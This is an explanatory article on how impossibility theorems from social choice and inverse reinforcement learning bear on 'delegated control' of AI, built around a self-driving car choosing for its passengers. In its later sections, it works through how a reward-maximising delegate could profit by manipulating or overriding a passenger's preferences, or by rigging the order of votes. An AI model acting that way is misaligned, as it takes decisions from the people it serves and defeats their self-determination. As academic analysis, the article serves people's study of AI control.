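# Impossibility theorems and the delegated control of AI

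## What delegated control is and what an impossibility theorem shows

Delegated control is an arrangement in which an artificial intelligence (AI) decides what is best for people in the long run and does it without waiting for orders. An impossibility theorem is a mathematical proof that no procedure can meet every condition on a stated list. These theorems are relevant to delegated control because an AI that acts on people's behalf has to learn what they want and reconcile their wishes where they conflict. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have long studied these tasks, mostly with elections, juries and committees in mind, and have proved that under certain conditions no perfect method exists.

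### Four types of control

The term comes from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, asks how a self-driving car might respond when its passenger says "Please stop the car!", and separates four types of control by the answer:

- Under explicit control the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway, because the AI takes the command almost literally.
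- Under implicit control the AI applies some common sense and stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder of the road.
- Under aligned control the AI uses a model of the passenger to work out the purpose of the command. The passenger is probably looking for a restroom, so the car pulls in at the first rest stop.
- Under delegated control the AI does not wait for a command. It stops the car at a gym, because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

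Yampolskiy and Mario Brcic of the University of Zagreb define four kinds of control more precisely in their survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021). Under explicit control, an agent acts on the desire a person has expressed. Under implicit control, it acts on a slightly reformulated version of that desire. Under aligned control, it acts on the desire it infers the person meant. Under delegated control, it decides for itself which desire would be best for the person in the long term and acts on that.

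*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines delegated control slightly differently, as acting on what the system believes humans would approve of. A tired passenger may object to the gym and still be better off for going, in which case the AI would stop there if it followed long-term benefit but drive on if it followed predicted approval. The long-term definition is more demanding because the AI has to judge the passenger's interests as well as predict the passenger's reaction.

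Delegated control also differs from asking an AI agent to book a trip or fix a program. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats that kind of delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility for a task. Economists call the party who hands over the task the principal, and they have long studied what happens when the delegate has different motives and may withhold information or put its own aims first. Under delegated control, the delegate also chooses the task, a choice that ordinary delegation leaves to the principal. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero consider agents with full autonomy, which people would have to trust with moral decisions, and doubt that anyone should ever permit such autonomy.

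Such an arrangement can arise without anyone choosing it. Uuk and colleagues exclude delegated control from their review, but they describe a related process that the International AI Safety Report calls passive loss of control. In this process, competitive pressure and trust in AI lead people to hand it important decisions, which then become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee.

### What a delegate would need

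In the car with one passenger, the AI needs to know that passenger's preferences to be right about the gym, but the passenger can't write them all down. People recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can specify it, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. The AI therefore has to learn from what the passenger does and says. It also needs the passenger to report preferences honestly, but a passenger who notices that loud complaints influence the car has a reason to complain loudly.

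When there are several passengers, the AI must combine their wishes. It must also combine their beliefs if they disagree about, for example, whether the road ahead is icy. Some conflicts are moral, so the AI needs a position on whether a passenger's right to refuse outweighs a benefit to the others, and on larger questions such as how much the interests of future people count. Someone must also decide how much the AI may do without being asked. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) models such a limit as a cap on the AI's actions, which could represent a limit on spending or tool use.

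Much of this list already applies to the training of language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes training on human feedback as an economic problem of eliciting preferences, aggregating them across people, giving people incentives to answer truthfully, and interpreting the result. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) find the aggregation problem at many other stages of development, from selecting training data to choosing what a system should optimise. They observe that developers usually solve it implicitly or not at all.

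### Rankings, utilities and rewards

Suppose the car has three passengers, Ana, Ben and Chloe. It can stop at the gym, stop at a restaurant or drive straight home.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | gym | restaurant | home |
| Ben | restaurant | home | gym |
| Chloe | home | gym | restaurant |

Each row is a ranking. A ranking is complete, meaning it covers every pair of options, and transitive, meaning that if Ana puts the gym above the restaurant and the restaurant above home, she also puts the gym above home. The three rows together are a preference profile. An aggregation rule is a function that turns a profile into a collective ranking or choice. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, R = F(R₁, …, Rₙ), where Rᵢ is the ranking of person i and R is the collective ranking. Two examples of aggregation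 rules are "do whatever Ana wants" and "rank the options by how many people put them first". The second produces a three-way tie here.

Under this definition, a rule is only a pairing of inputs with outputs. Two computer programs that give the same answer for every profile count as the same rule, however differently they work inside. Bachmann and colleagues can therefore model a deployed AI system as an aggregation rule even though no one wrote a voting procedure into it.

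A ranking leaves out how much a person cares. A utility function puts that in, by giving each option a number:

| | Gym | Restaurant | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Chloe | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 19 | 7 |

If the numbers are comparable between people, so that one point means the same for Chloe as for Ana, the delegate can add them up and go to the restaurant. If they are not comparable, each person's scale is arbitrary, and multiplying Chloe's numbers by ten describes her just as well as before. But the totals then become 30 for the gym, 19 for the restaurant and 34 for home, so home wins instead of the restaurant.

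Scholars have long disputed whether such comparisons make sense. Kenneth Arrow, the economist who founded the modern theory of collective choice, wrote that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Amartya Sen replied that a planner who ranks options by social welfare may be justified in using them. The dispute matters for delegated control because many of the theorems apply only to a delegate that has rankings and nothing more.

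A reward function, like a utility function, gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is. But a utility function describes a person, while engineers train a machine to score well on a reward function.

The best-known way to obtain a reward function from human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions and follow instructions. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the choices. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with further training. The standard method uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring answer y to answer y′ is 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))), where r is the reward. Equal rewards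 give a chance of 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent. In the last step, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Developers now use RLHF alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A chatbot trained this way still waits for its user's questions, so it is not under delegated control, but its reward function already combines many people's judgements into a single score.

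### What an impossibility theorem is

The three passengers' rankings prove a small impossibility theorem. No aggregation rule can meet three conditions at once: accept every possible profile, order any two options as the majority does, and always output a ranking. Ana and Chloe prefer the gym to the restaurant, Ana and Ben prefer the restaurant to home, and Ben and Chloe prefer home to the gym. A rule that follows the majority on every pair would have to put the gym above the restaurant, the restaurant above home, and home above the gym, which no ranking can do. This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle, after Nicolas de Condorcet, who published it in 1785.

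Leaving ties aside, there are 6 ways to rank three options, and so 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles for three people. A rule assigns one of the 6 rankings to each profile, which makes 6²¹⁶ possible rules, a number with 169 digits. The single profile above rules out all of them, including those nobody has thought of. This is a much stronger result than many people having tried and failed. Yampolskiy quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on the two meanings of "impossible": a mathematical proof from specified axioms, which is what a theorem requires, and "I can't see any way to do that".

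The same dependence on axioms is what limits a theorem's reach. Remove any one condition and the proof no longer goes through, so each condition marks a possible way out. In the car there are three:

- Restrict the profiles. Had Chloe put the restaurant above the gym, majorities would have ranked the restaurant first, home second and the gym last, with no contradiction.
- Overrule a majority on at least one pair. Adding up the utilities in the table does this: it puts the restaurant above the gym, although two passengers out of three prefer the gym.
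- Give up the collective ranking, and pick the destination by lot, for instance.

Arrow's theorem, the most famous result of this type, has the same structure but replaces the majority condition with weaker ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it leaves a choice between relaxing one of the conditions and defending the use of richer information than rankings. Logic does not settle which option a delegate's principals should accept. An option that does little harm in one setting may be intolerable in another.

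### Four kinds of limit

Brcic and Yampolskiy sort the impossibility results that bear on AI by mechanism: deduction, induction, indistinguishability, trade-offs and intractability. For someone who wants to build or restrain a delegate, it is more useful to sort them by what would have to change for the obstacle to go away, which gives four kinds of limit.

Sometimes no rule meets all the conditions, as in the passengers' cycle. Brcic and Yampolskiy class Arrow's theorem and the main theorems on fairness and on future populations as trade-offs of the same sort. Better data will not help, because the cycle would remain even if the delegate knew all three rankings perfectly, and only a change in the conditions removes it.

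Sometimes a good rule exists but the data cannot determine its inputs. Ana's ranking fits utilities of 10, 9 and 0, and it fits 10, 1 and 0 equally well. However many times she repeats the ranking, the delegate will not learn whether she would mind the restaurant. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it, and Ana's utilities are not identifiable from her ranking. Determining them requires a different kind of data or an added assumption. This problem is harder to overcome than an ordinary shortage of evidence, where more of the same data gradually narrows the possibilities.

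Even when an answer exists and the data are enough to determine it, finding it can take too much time, memory, computing power or human patience. For example, a thousand candidate replies to one prompt make 499,500 pairs, more than any annotator will compare. A better procedure or a faster machine may move this kind of limit.

The last kind concerns guarantees. A procedure that cannot succeed perfectly may still come within a known distance of the best outcome, or succeed with a known probability. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the limits of deduction rule out a 100 per cent guarantee of safety but that probabilistic guarantees are still possible, and they ask how much is enough. The answer depends heavily on the stakes. A delegate that secures half the achievable benefit may be good enough for choosing restaurants. Yampolskiy, who is concerned with human extinction, holds that partial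 safety is not sufficient.

Yampolskiy's larger claim is that controlling AI requires solving several sub-problems that researchers in other fields, including social choice, have already proved unsolvable. If so, he argues, the control problem is also unsolvable.

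## Inferring a person's preferences from behaviour

What people do is the most obvious evidence of what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that works backwards from a person's behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

### How the inference works

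The usual model of a person's surroundings is a Markov decision process. Apart from the reward, it has four parts: the states a person can be in, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in every state. The observer observes the policy and looks for a reward function R that would lead a person to follow it.

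Inferring preferences from behaviour requires a model of how people choose. Ng and Russell assumed that the person acts optimally. Many later methods assume Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of taking action a in state s is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). Q(s, a) is the expected total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. With two actions, this gives the same logistic curve as the Bradley–Terry model.

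*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists independently arrived at nearly the same formulas while trying to predict the effects of policies with little precedent, such as a cut in Denmark's very high tax on new cars. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. The method suits route choice because drivers repeatedly face the same kind of choice and mostly want to arrive, but a delegate that has to judge what is best for someone in the long run has neither advantage.

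### Rewards that behaviour cannot separate

Even if the data are perfect and the person never makes a mistake, many reward functions fit their behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) points out that some of this ambiguity is harmless. The scale of the rewards is arbitrary, as with Chloe's utilities, and adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the preferences, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four places express the same preferences as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A reward function that values everything equally also fits any behaviour, since someone who doesn't care has no reason to choose one thing over another. Other ambiguities come from the environment. If Ana's car only ever passes a gym and a restaurant, we can't tell from her choices what she thinks of the cinema.

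A subtler ambiguity, known as potential shaping, comes from the timing of rewards. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, and replace the reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and E stands for the expected value. Ana now receives a bonus of Φ in every state, but she has already paid for it, at a discount, in the state before. The bonuses and payments cancel out on average, except for the bonus in the state where she starts, which she can't influence. She therefore behaves exactly as before.

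The behaviour of a noisily rational person determines the reward of each action in each state only up to this family of changes, however much of it we observe. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out this theorem, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends such results to much more general sets of states and actions. Researchers can pick one member of the family by adding a normalisation constraint, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) does, but the constraint is a convention that observing behaviour cannot confirm.

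*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the ambiguity is harmless if the person really is Boltzmann-rational and the observer uses the inferred reward in the same environment, because all the candidate rewards then rank every policy in the same order. But if the transition probabilities or the discount factor change even slightly, two rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well can be as far apart as any two rewards can be.

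Suppose a shortcut gets Ana home early half the time and late half the time, and her choices imply that it is worth 4 points to her on average. Early and late arrival could each be worth 4 points, or they could be worth 1,004 and −996, which also average 4. If the chance of arriving early rises to 51 per cent, the shortcut is still worth 4 points in the first case but 24 in the second. A delegate changes its passenger's environment by acting in it, so it can't assume that conditions will stay the same.

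### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

So far, the observer has known how Ana turns what she wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function represents what the person wants. The planner maps a reward function to a policy and contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

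Armstrong and Mindermann set aside any shortage of data by assuming that the observer has perfect knowledge of π and of the environment. The observer can already predict what the person will do in every situation, so further watching would add nothing.

Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof takes one step. Pick any R, and let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π. Behaviour alone therefore puts no restriction at all on R. In terms of probability, judging how well a reward function explains behaviour means adding up over planners:

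P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p).

The observer can't calculate the sum without first deciding how likely each planner is. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's principle that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

For example, Ana pays for a gym membership but always has the car drive her home after work. On Sundays she has it drive her to her sister's. Her friends think she wants to be fit but gives in to tiredness, and that she loves her sister. The table lists her friends' explanation first, then three that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate.

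| Planner | Reward function | What would serve Ana best if this were right |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in to tiredness but is otherwise sensible | Values fitness and time with her sister | The gym after work, her sister's on Sundays |
| Indifferent: produces Ana's actual behaviour whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Anything at all |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Ana does, 0 for anything else | Home after work, her sister's on Sundays |
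| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Ana does, 0 for anything else | Anywhere but home after work, anywhere but her sister's on Sundays |

All four explanations predict the same trips, so observing more trips cannot show which is right. They differ only in what they imply a delegate should do. The friends' explanation also has an opposite, in which Ana wants to be unfit and to avoid her sister, but chooses actions that defeat those aims, and so behaves as she does now.

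The person's beliefs are another unknown. Ana might drive past the gym because she wrongly thinks it closes at six. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies a wider version of this problem, in which an agent's whole model of the world can be only partly identified from its behaviour, and examines what the agent might do when conditions change.

### What a wrong guess can cost

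Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a delegate that doesn't know R has limited hope of finding a cautious plan that does fairly well whatever R turns out to be. They use a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) about machines that receive a faulty reward signal, such as a house robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower. Armstrong and Mindermann treat a person's imperfect behaviour as a faulty signal of the same kind.

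The regret of a policy is the difference between the reward it earns and the reward the best policy would have earned. For any policy π that the delegate follows,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

For some reward function, the delegate's regret is at least half the worst regret that any policy could have. Everitt and colleagues prove this by pairing a reward function R with a mirror reward that gives 1 − r points wherever R gives r. Suppose that over ten evenings the best plan earns 10 points under R and the worst earns 0. A plan that earns 7 points under R earns 3 under the mirror reward, so it falls 3 points short of the best plan under R and 7 short of the best plan under the mirror reward. The two losses always add up to 10, so at least one of them must be 5 or more. The evidence fits both rewards equally well, so the delegate can't tell which loss it will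 suffer.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar result. If the set of possible reward functions is varied enough, every policy loses at least half of the attainable value in the worst case.

The bound describes the worst case and depends on treating every reward function as possible, including the one on which Ana hates everything she does. Everitt and colleagues call their result unsurprising, since allowing every kind of corruption leaves no connection between the observed reward and the true one. Even excluding only the mirror-image reward functions would weaken the bound, but that requires an assumption.

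### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

When too many explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference favours the degenerate explanations of Ana, although they look contrived.

They measure an object's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any compatible pair determines the policy, because applying p to R gives π, so the shortest program for a compatible pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The degenerate pairs need only a program for π and a few more lines. For the greedy planner, those lines find the action with the highest reward and give 1 point to whatever π would do. All three pairs are therefore close to the minimum complexity. The program for the mirror image of any pair needs only two more minus signs than the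 original, so simplicity barely distinguishes a reward function from its opposite.

They then argue that the explanation people would accept is far from the simplest one. It would have to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation would also have to settle what counts as a mistake, which people in different cultures disagree about.

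The parts of this argument differ in strength:

- Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any policy and that the degenerate pairs are compatible. The half-regret bound is also a theorem, provided that every reward function is possible.
- The claims that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as possible, and that mirror images are about equally complex, are semi-formal. They follow if the computer language can express a handful of basic operations briefly. In a language that abbreviated the friends' explanation to a single 0 and made everything else extremely long, both claims would be false. No agreed definition of a reasonable language exists.
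- That the acceptable explanation is much more complex than the minimum is a conjecture, which they support with qualitative arguments.

The conjecture is the weak point of the argument. If Ana's brain contains something like wants and a flawed planner, the friends' explanation may be the shortest way to generate her behaviour, even if it is very complicated. The same reasoning might also apply to physics, which explains events by laws and starting conditions. A "law" that merely lists every event would be a degenerate explanation of the same sort, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. Finally, one explanation can be much more probable than another even when the two are "about equally complex". If each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's probability, one that is ten bits shorter is about a thousand times more likely.

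These objections don't affect the first theorem, and they don't establish that the simplest explanation is the acceptable one. Every compatible pair predicts Ana's trips equally well, but a delegate separates R from p and acts on R alone, so what it does depends on which pair it uses. Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help either. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the degenerate pairs remain simple when the measure also penalises slow programs.

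### Assumptions that narrow the answer

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy uses the theorem in his case against the controllability of AI. He concludes that learning from people's existing choices is not enough on its own to make an AI ethical. This follows from the theorem, but the theorem applies only to an observer who assumes nothing about how people err. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves write that it is "no reason for despair".

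They call the missing ingredients normative assumptions. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and no amount of observation can supply them. People evidently have such assumptions, because they often agree that a friend is acting against her own interests. The designers of Ana's car might assume that people choose badly when they are tired, or that a choice someone regrets the next morning was a mistake. Either assumption could favour the gym, but the designers could not learn either one from her trips.

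Evidence from inside the person's head could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and matches her opponent Bob's bet. She may want the money and trust the odds, which are in her favour. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is even better. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, but they lead to the same action. Someone who could read the procedure in Alice's head would see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, and whether she bets when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. They would still have to assume that they had correctly identified what the parts of the procedure stand for.

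A more common approach is to assume a model of the planner and hope that it is nearly right. Skalse and Abate work out how much error the usual models tolerate, and find that the assumption of perfect optimality tolerates none. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality still recovers the right optimal policies if the person takes every action with some probability and takes the best one most often. Random slips therefore don't mislead this observer, but Ana's habit does. She goes home every evening, so the observer will conclude that she wants to go home.

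Mistakes about the person's discount factor or the environment's transition probabilities can do more damage. If the observer is even slightly wrong about either, the inferred reward can be almost unrelated to the person's real one. Small errors in the observed policy can have a similar effect, but the proof shows this only for rewards that are very close to zero everywhere, which Skalse and Abate consider unlikely in practice. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors but better models reduced them. These results suggest that designers can benefit from improving their models step by step, though they don't guarantee it.

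The observer can also watch the person in more than one environment. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can set any transition probabilities over a fixed set of states and actions can recover R, except for its scale and zero point, from a small number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. Their proof assumes that the person acts optimally in every experiment. If the person makes systematic mistakes, new environments only show more of what the same unknown planner does.

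Inferring preferences is harder still when the person and the AI respond to each other, as a passenger and a delegate would. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that when a follower responds to a leader's strategy, it can be impossible to recover the follower's exact reward by observing one fixed pair of strategies. In some cases, no leader strategy reveals enough even for the easier goal of finding a reward that leads to nearly the same responses.

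Asking people directly raises similar difficulties, because an answer is also behaviour, and interpreting it requires a model of how people answer. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) found in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that comparisons between courses of action, like demonstrations, can leave the reward only partly identifiable even with infinite data. How much of the reward remains ambiguous depends on what people have in mind when they compare.

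Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare two short clips of a speeding car. The first ends just before the car would hit a brick wall, and in the second the car escapes a crash with a scrape. Most methods assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward, which here would be the first. Knox and colleagues suggest that people instead judge how far the driver's decisions fall short of the best possible ones, and so prefer the escape.

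If people judge clips by the quality of the decisions in them, unlimited comparisons are enough to find a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. If they judge by total reward, this is not guaranteed in several situations. One is when their answers contain no random variation, because that variation shows how strongly they prefer one clip to the other. In tests with human volunteers, the decision-quality model predicted choices better than the total-reward model. But it assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is less plausible for long-term questions on which the delegate knows more than they do. Pooling comparisons from many people raises further problems.

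*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the person as a teacher. The person and the machine work towards the same reward, which only the person knows. The paper proves that it is then a mistake for the person to act as if alone, because an informative demonstration can lead to more reward than an efficient one. The scheme fails if the machine misinterprets the demonstration. For example, Everitt and colleagues describe a machine that systematically mistakes an action in one state for a wish to stay in that state.

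### Preferences that conflict or change

All these methods look for one reward function, but a person may not have a consistent one. Most of them assume a constant discount factor, while many behavioural studies suggest that people discount hyperbolically, giving extra weight to whatever is immediate. Suppose an evening's rest is worth 10 points to Ana immediately, a workout is worth 20 points two days later, and she divides each value by one plus the delay in days. A week before, she values the rest at 10/8 = 1.25 and the workout at 20/10 = 2, so she plans to go to the gym. On the evening itself, she values the rest at 10 and the workout at 20/3 ≈ 6.7, so she goes home. With a constant daily discount factor γ, she would value the workout at 2γ² times the rest on both occasions and never change her mind.

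A delegate must then choose between Ana's plan and her wish at the time. Brcic and Yampolskiy ask how to define alignment for people whose short-term and long-term values conflict, but leave the question open. Their definition of delegated control favours the long term, which would mean going to the gym. But someone who always follows the plan may never rest, and nothing in Ana's behaviour makes her plan more authentic than her wish.

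The right answer might instead be what Ana would want after careful thought. Armstrong and Mindermann review evidence that such preferences are unstable too. The order of survey questions can affect how people assess their own values. In an experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, participants disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known decision puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A delegate could perhaps learn what Ana would conclude after each possible discussion, but it would again need a normative assumption to decide which discussion should count.

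The problem becomes more serious when the delegate can influence what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann give the mild example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they like the products. In their model, a delegate can either leave a person alone or change her so that she pursues some other reward function. Her behaviour after a change fits several explanations, including that she is rational and truly has the new preferences, and that her preferences are the same as before but the delegate has overridden them. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding as putting a person in a situation where her own behaviour leads to high regret under her reward function, so the definition can be applied only after deciding which reward function is hers.

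A delegate that maximises expected reward may have a reason to override a person's preferences even if it is nearly certain what they are. Suppose Ana can earn at most 1 point a day. Her real preferences allow 60 points over 100 days, but the car could give her a new taste so easy to satisfy that she would earn all 100. Satisfying it would leave her with 59.8 points by her original preferences. If the car assigns a 1 per cent chance that the new taste would be truly hers, changing her gives an expected 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 59.8 = 60.2 points, slightly more than the 60 from leaving her alone.

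If Ana makes mistakes, the car gains even without that 1 per cent, either by making her pursue her own goals perfectly or by taking the decisions away from her. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model leaves out mental integrity and self-determination, which most people would cite in objecting to this. The model also has no neutral starting point, so failing to make someone perfectly rational counts as overriding her too.

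Suppose the car stops at the gym unasked, and after three months Ana has come to love exercise. By her old preferences, the car was wrong to stop, but that standard would also make it wrong for any delegate to help someone acquire a new interest. Her new preferences would justify the stop, but the same reasoning would justify a delegate that manipulates its passengers into being easy to please. To allow the gym stop and rule out the manipulation, the car's designers need a rule about which ways of changing a person are acceptable, and they can't infer that rule from a record of her trips.

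## Combining many people's rankings: Arrow's theorem

Suppose a delegate has overcome all these difficulties and knows exactly how each of its passengers ranks the options. It still has to turn several rankings into one decision. Around 1950, Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for doing this can meet all of a short list of modest-looking conditions.

### The trouble with majorities

Ana ranks the gym first, then the restaurant, then home. Ben ranks the restaurant first, then home, then the gym. Chloe ranks home first, then the gym, then the restaurant. These rankings form a Condorcet cycle, so wherever the car goes, two of the three passengers would have preferred the same other place.

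The car could hold two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option. If the first vote is between the gym and the restaurant, the gym wins and then loses to home. If it is between the restaurant and home, the passengers end up at the gym, and if it is between home and the gym, they end up at the restaurant. A delegate that chooses the order of the votes can therefore get any of the three results while following the majority in every vote.

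Real voters sometimes produce such cycles. In 2022, three candidates stood for a seat on the school board in Oakland, California. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) used the ranked ballots to count the votes between each pair of candidates. Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Oakland's voting system eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes. This was Manigo, so Hutchinson won the seat by beating Resnick.

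### What Arrow proved

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the modern version of the theorem, which has five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule accepts every possible preference profile.
- Collective ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties.
- Unanimity: if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
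- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose every strict preference appears in the collective ranking, whatever the others want.

If there are at least three options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting on each pair of options fails only the second, and "do whatever Ana wants" fails only the last. With just two options, majority voting meets all five.

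A dictator in this sense need not have any power. The encyclopedia gives the example of Zelig, who sits on a committee of three and always adopts the preferences of whoever is next to him. He is on the winning side of every majority vote, so he counts as a dictator if the only possible profiles are ones in which he agrees with a neighbor. The label fits better when the domain is unrestricted, because the dictator then prevails even in profiles where everyone else disagrees.

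### The proof

The proof shows that any rule meeting the first four conditions has a dictator. It relies on the concept of a decisive group. A group is decisive on one option over another if the collective ranking puts the first above the second whenever all the group's members do, however everyone else ranks them.

The first step is to show that a group's influence over one pair of options extends to other pairs. Suppose the rule puts the gym above the restaurant whenever Ana and Ben prefer the gym and Chloe prefers the restaurant. Then Ana and Ben are also decisive on the gym over home. To show this, take any profile in which they both prefer the gym to home, however Chloe ranks those two. Now move the restaurant between the gym and home in Ana's and Ben's rankings, and to the top of Chloe's.

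- The collective ranking puts the gym above the restaurant, because Ana and Ben prefer the gym and Chloe doesn't.
- It puts the restaurant above home, because all three passengers do.
- By transitivity, it puts the gym above home.

By independence, moving the restaurant can't affect how the gym compares with home. So the gym comes out above home whenever Ana and Ben both rank it higher, whatever Chloe thinks. A similar argument, in which everyone ranks home above the gym and Chloe puts the gym last, shows that Ana and Ben are also decisive on home over the restaurant. Repeating these two arguments shows that they are decisive on every pair of options, in both directions.

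The second step is that a decisive group of two or more contains a smaller decisive group. Suppose Ana and Ben are decisive, and the three passengers have the cyclic rankings they started with. Ana and Ben both prefer the restaurant to home, so the collective ranking puts the restaurant above home. There are then two possibilities for the gym:

- The gym is above home. Only Ana wanted this, since Ben and Chloe both prefer home. By independence, she gets her way whenever the three of them rank this pair as they do here, so by the first step she is decisive on every pair.
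- The gym is not above home. It must then be below the restaurant, which only Ben wanted, since Ana and Chloe both prefer the gym. By the same reasoning, Ben is decisive on every pair.

In a larger population, we can split any decisive group into two parts, give one part Ana's ranking and the other Ben's, and give Chloe's to everyone outside the group. One of the two parts must be decisive. By unanimity, the whole population is decisive, so we can start there and keep splitting the decisive part until only one person is left, who is the dictator. The population has to be finite because otherwise the splitting might never get down to one person.

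### Restricting the preferences

One way to avoid Arrow's impossibility is to restrict the profiles, because some may never arise. Suppose the passengers are choosing a temperature for the car. Ana likes 18 degrees best, Ben 21 and Chloe 24, and each likes a temperature less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Ben's favourite, the median, beats any warmer temperature with Ana's support and any colder one with Chloe's. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked along the same scale, majority voting always yields a ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top.

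If the number of voters is even, ties can still break transitivity. Hervé Moulin's solution was to add a "phantom" voter whose ranking never changes. But someone has to choose that ranking, and it can decide close votes.

This way out keeps Arrow's other four conditions, but it requires single-peaked preferences, and the passengers' preferences about destinations aren't single-peaked. When preferences over three options are single-peaked, nobody ranks the middle option last. Here, whichever destination is put in the middle, some passenger ranks it last. Choosing along two dimensions at once is also a problem. If the passengers choose a temperature and a music volume together, an option that beats all others exists only under a symmetry condition that Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, call highly unlikely in large elections.

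Majorities are especially unstable when people divide a fixed sum and each wants as much as possible. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have 100 dollars to share:

| Division | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Who prefers the next division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 40 | 0 | Ben and Chloe |
| Second | 0 | 60 | 40 | Ana and Chloe |
| Third | 40 | 0 | 60 | Ana and Ben prefer the first |

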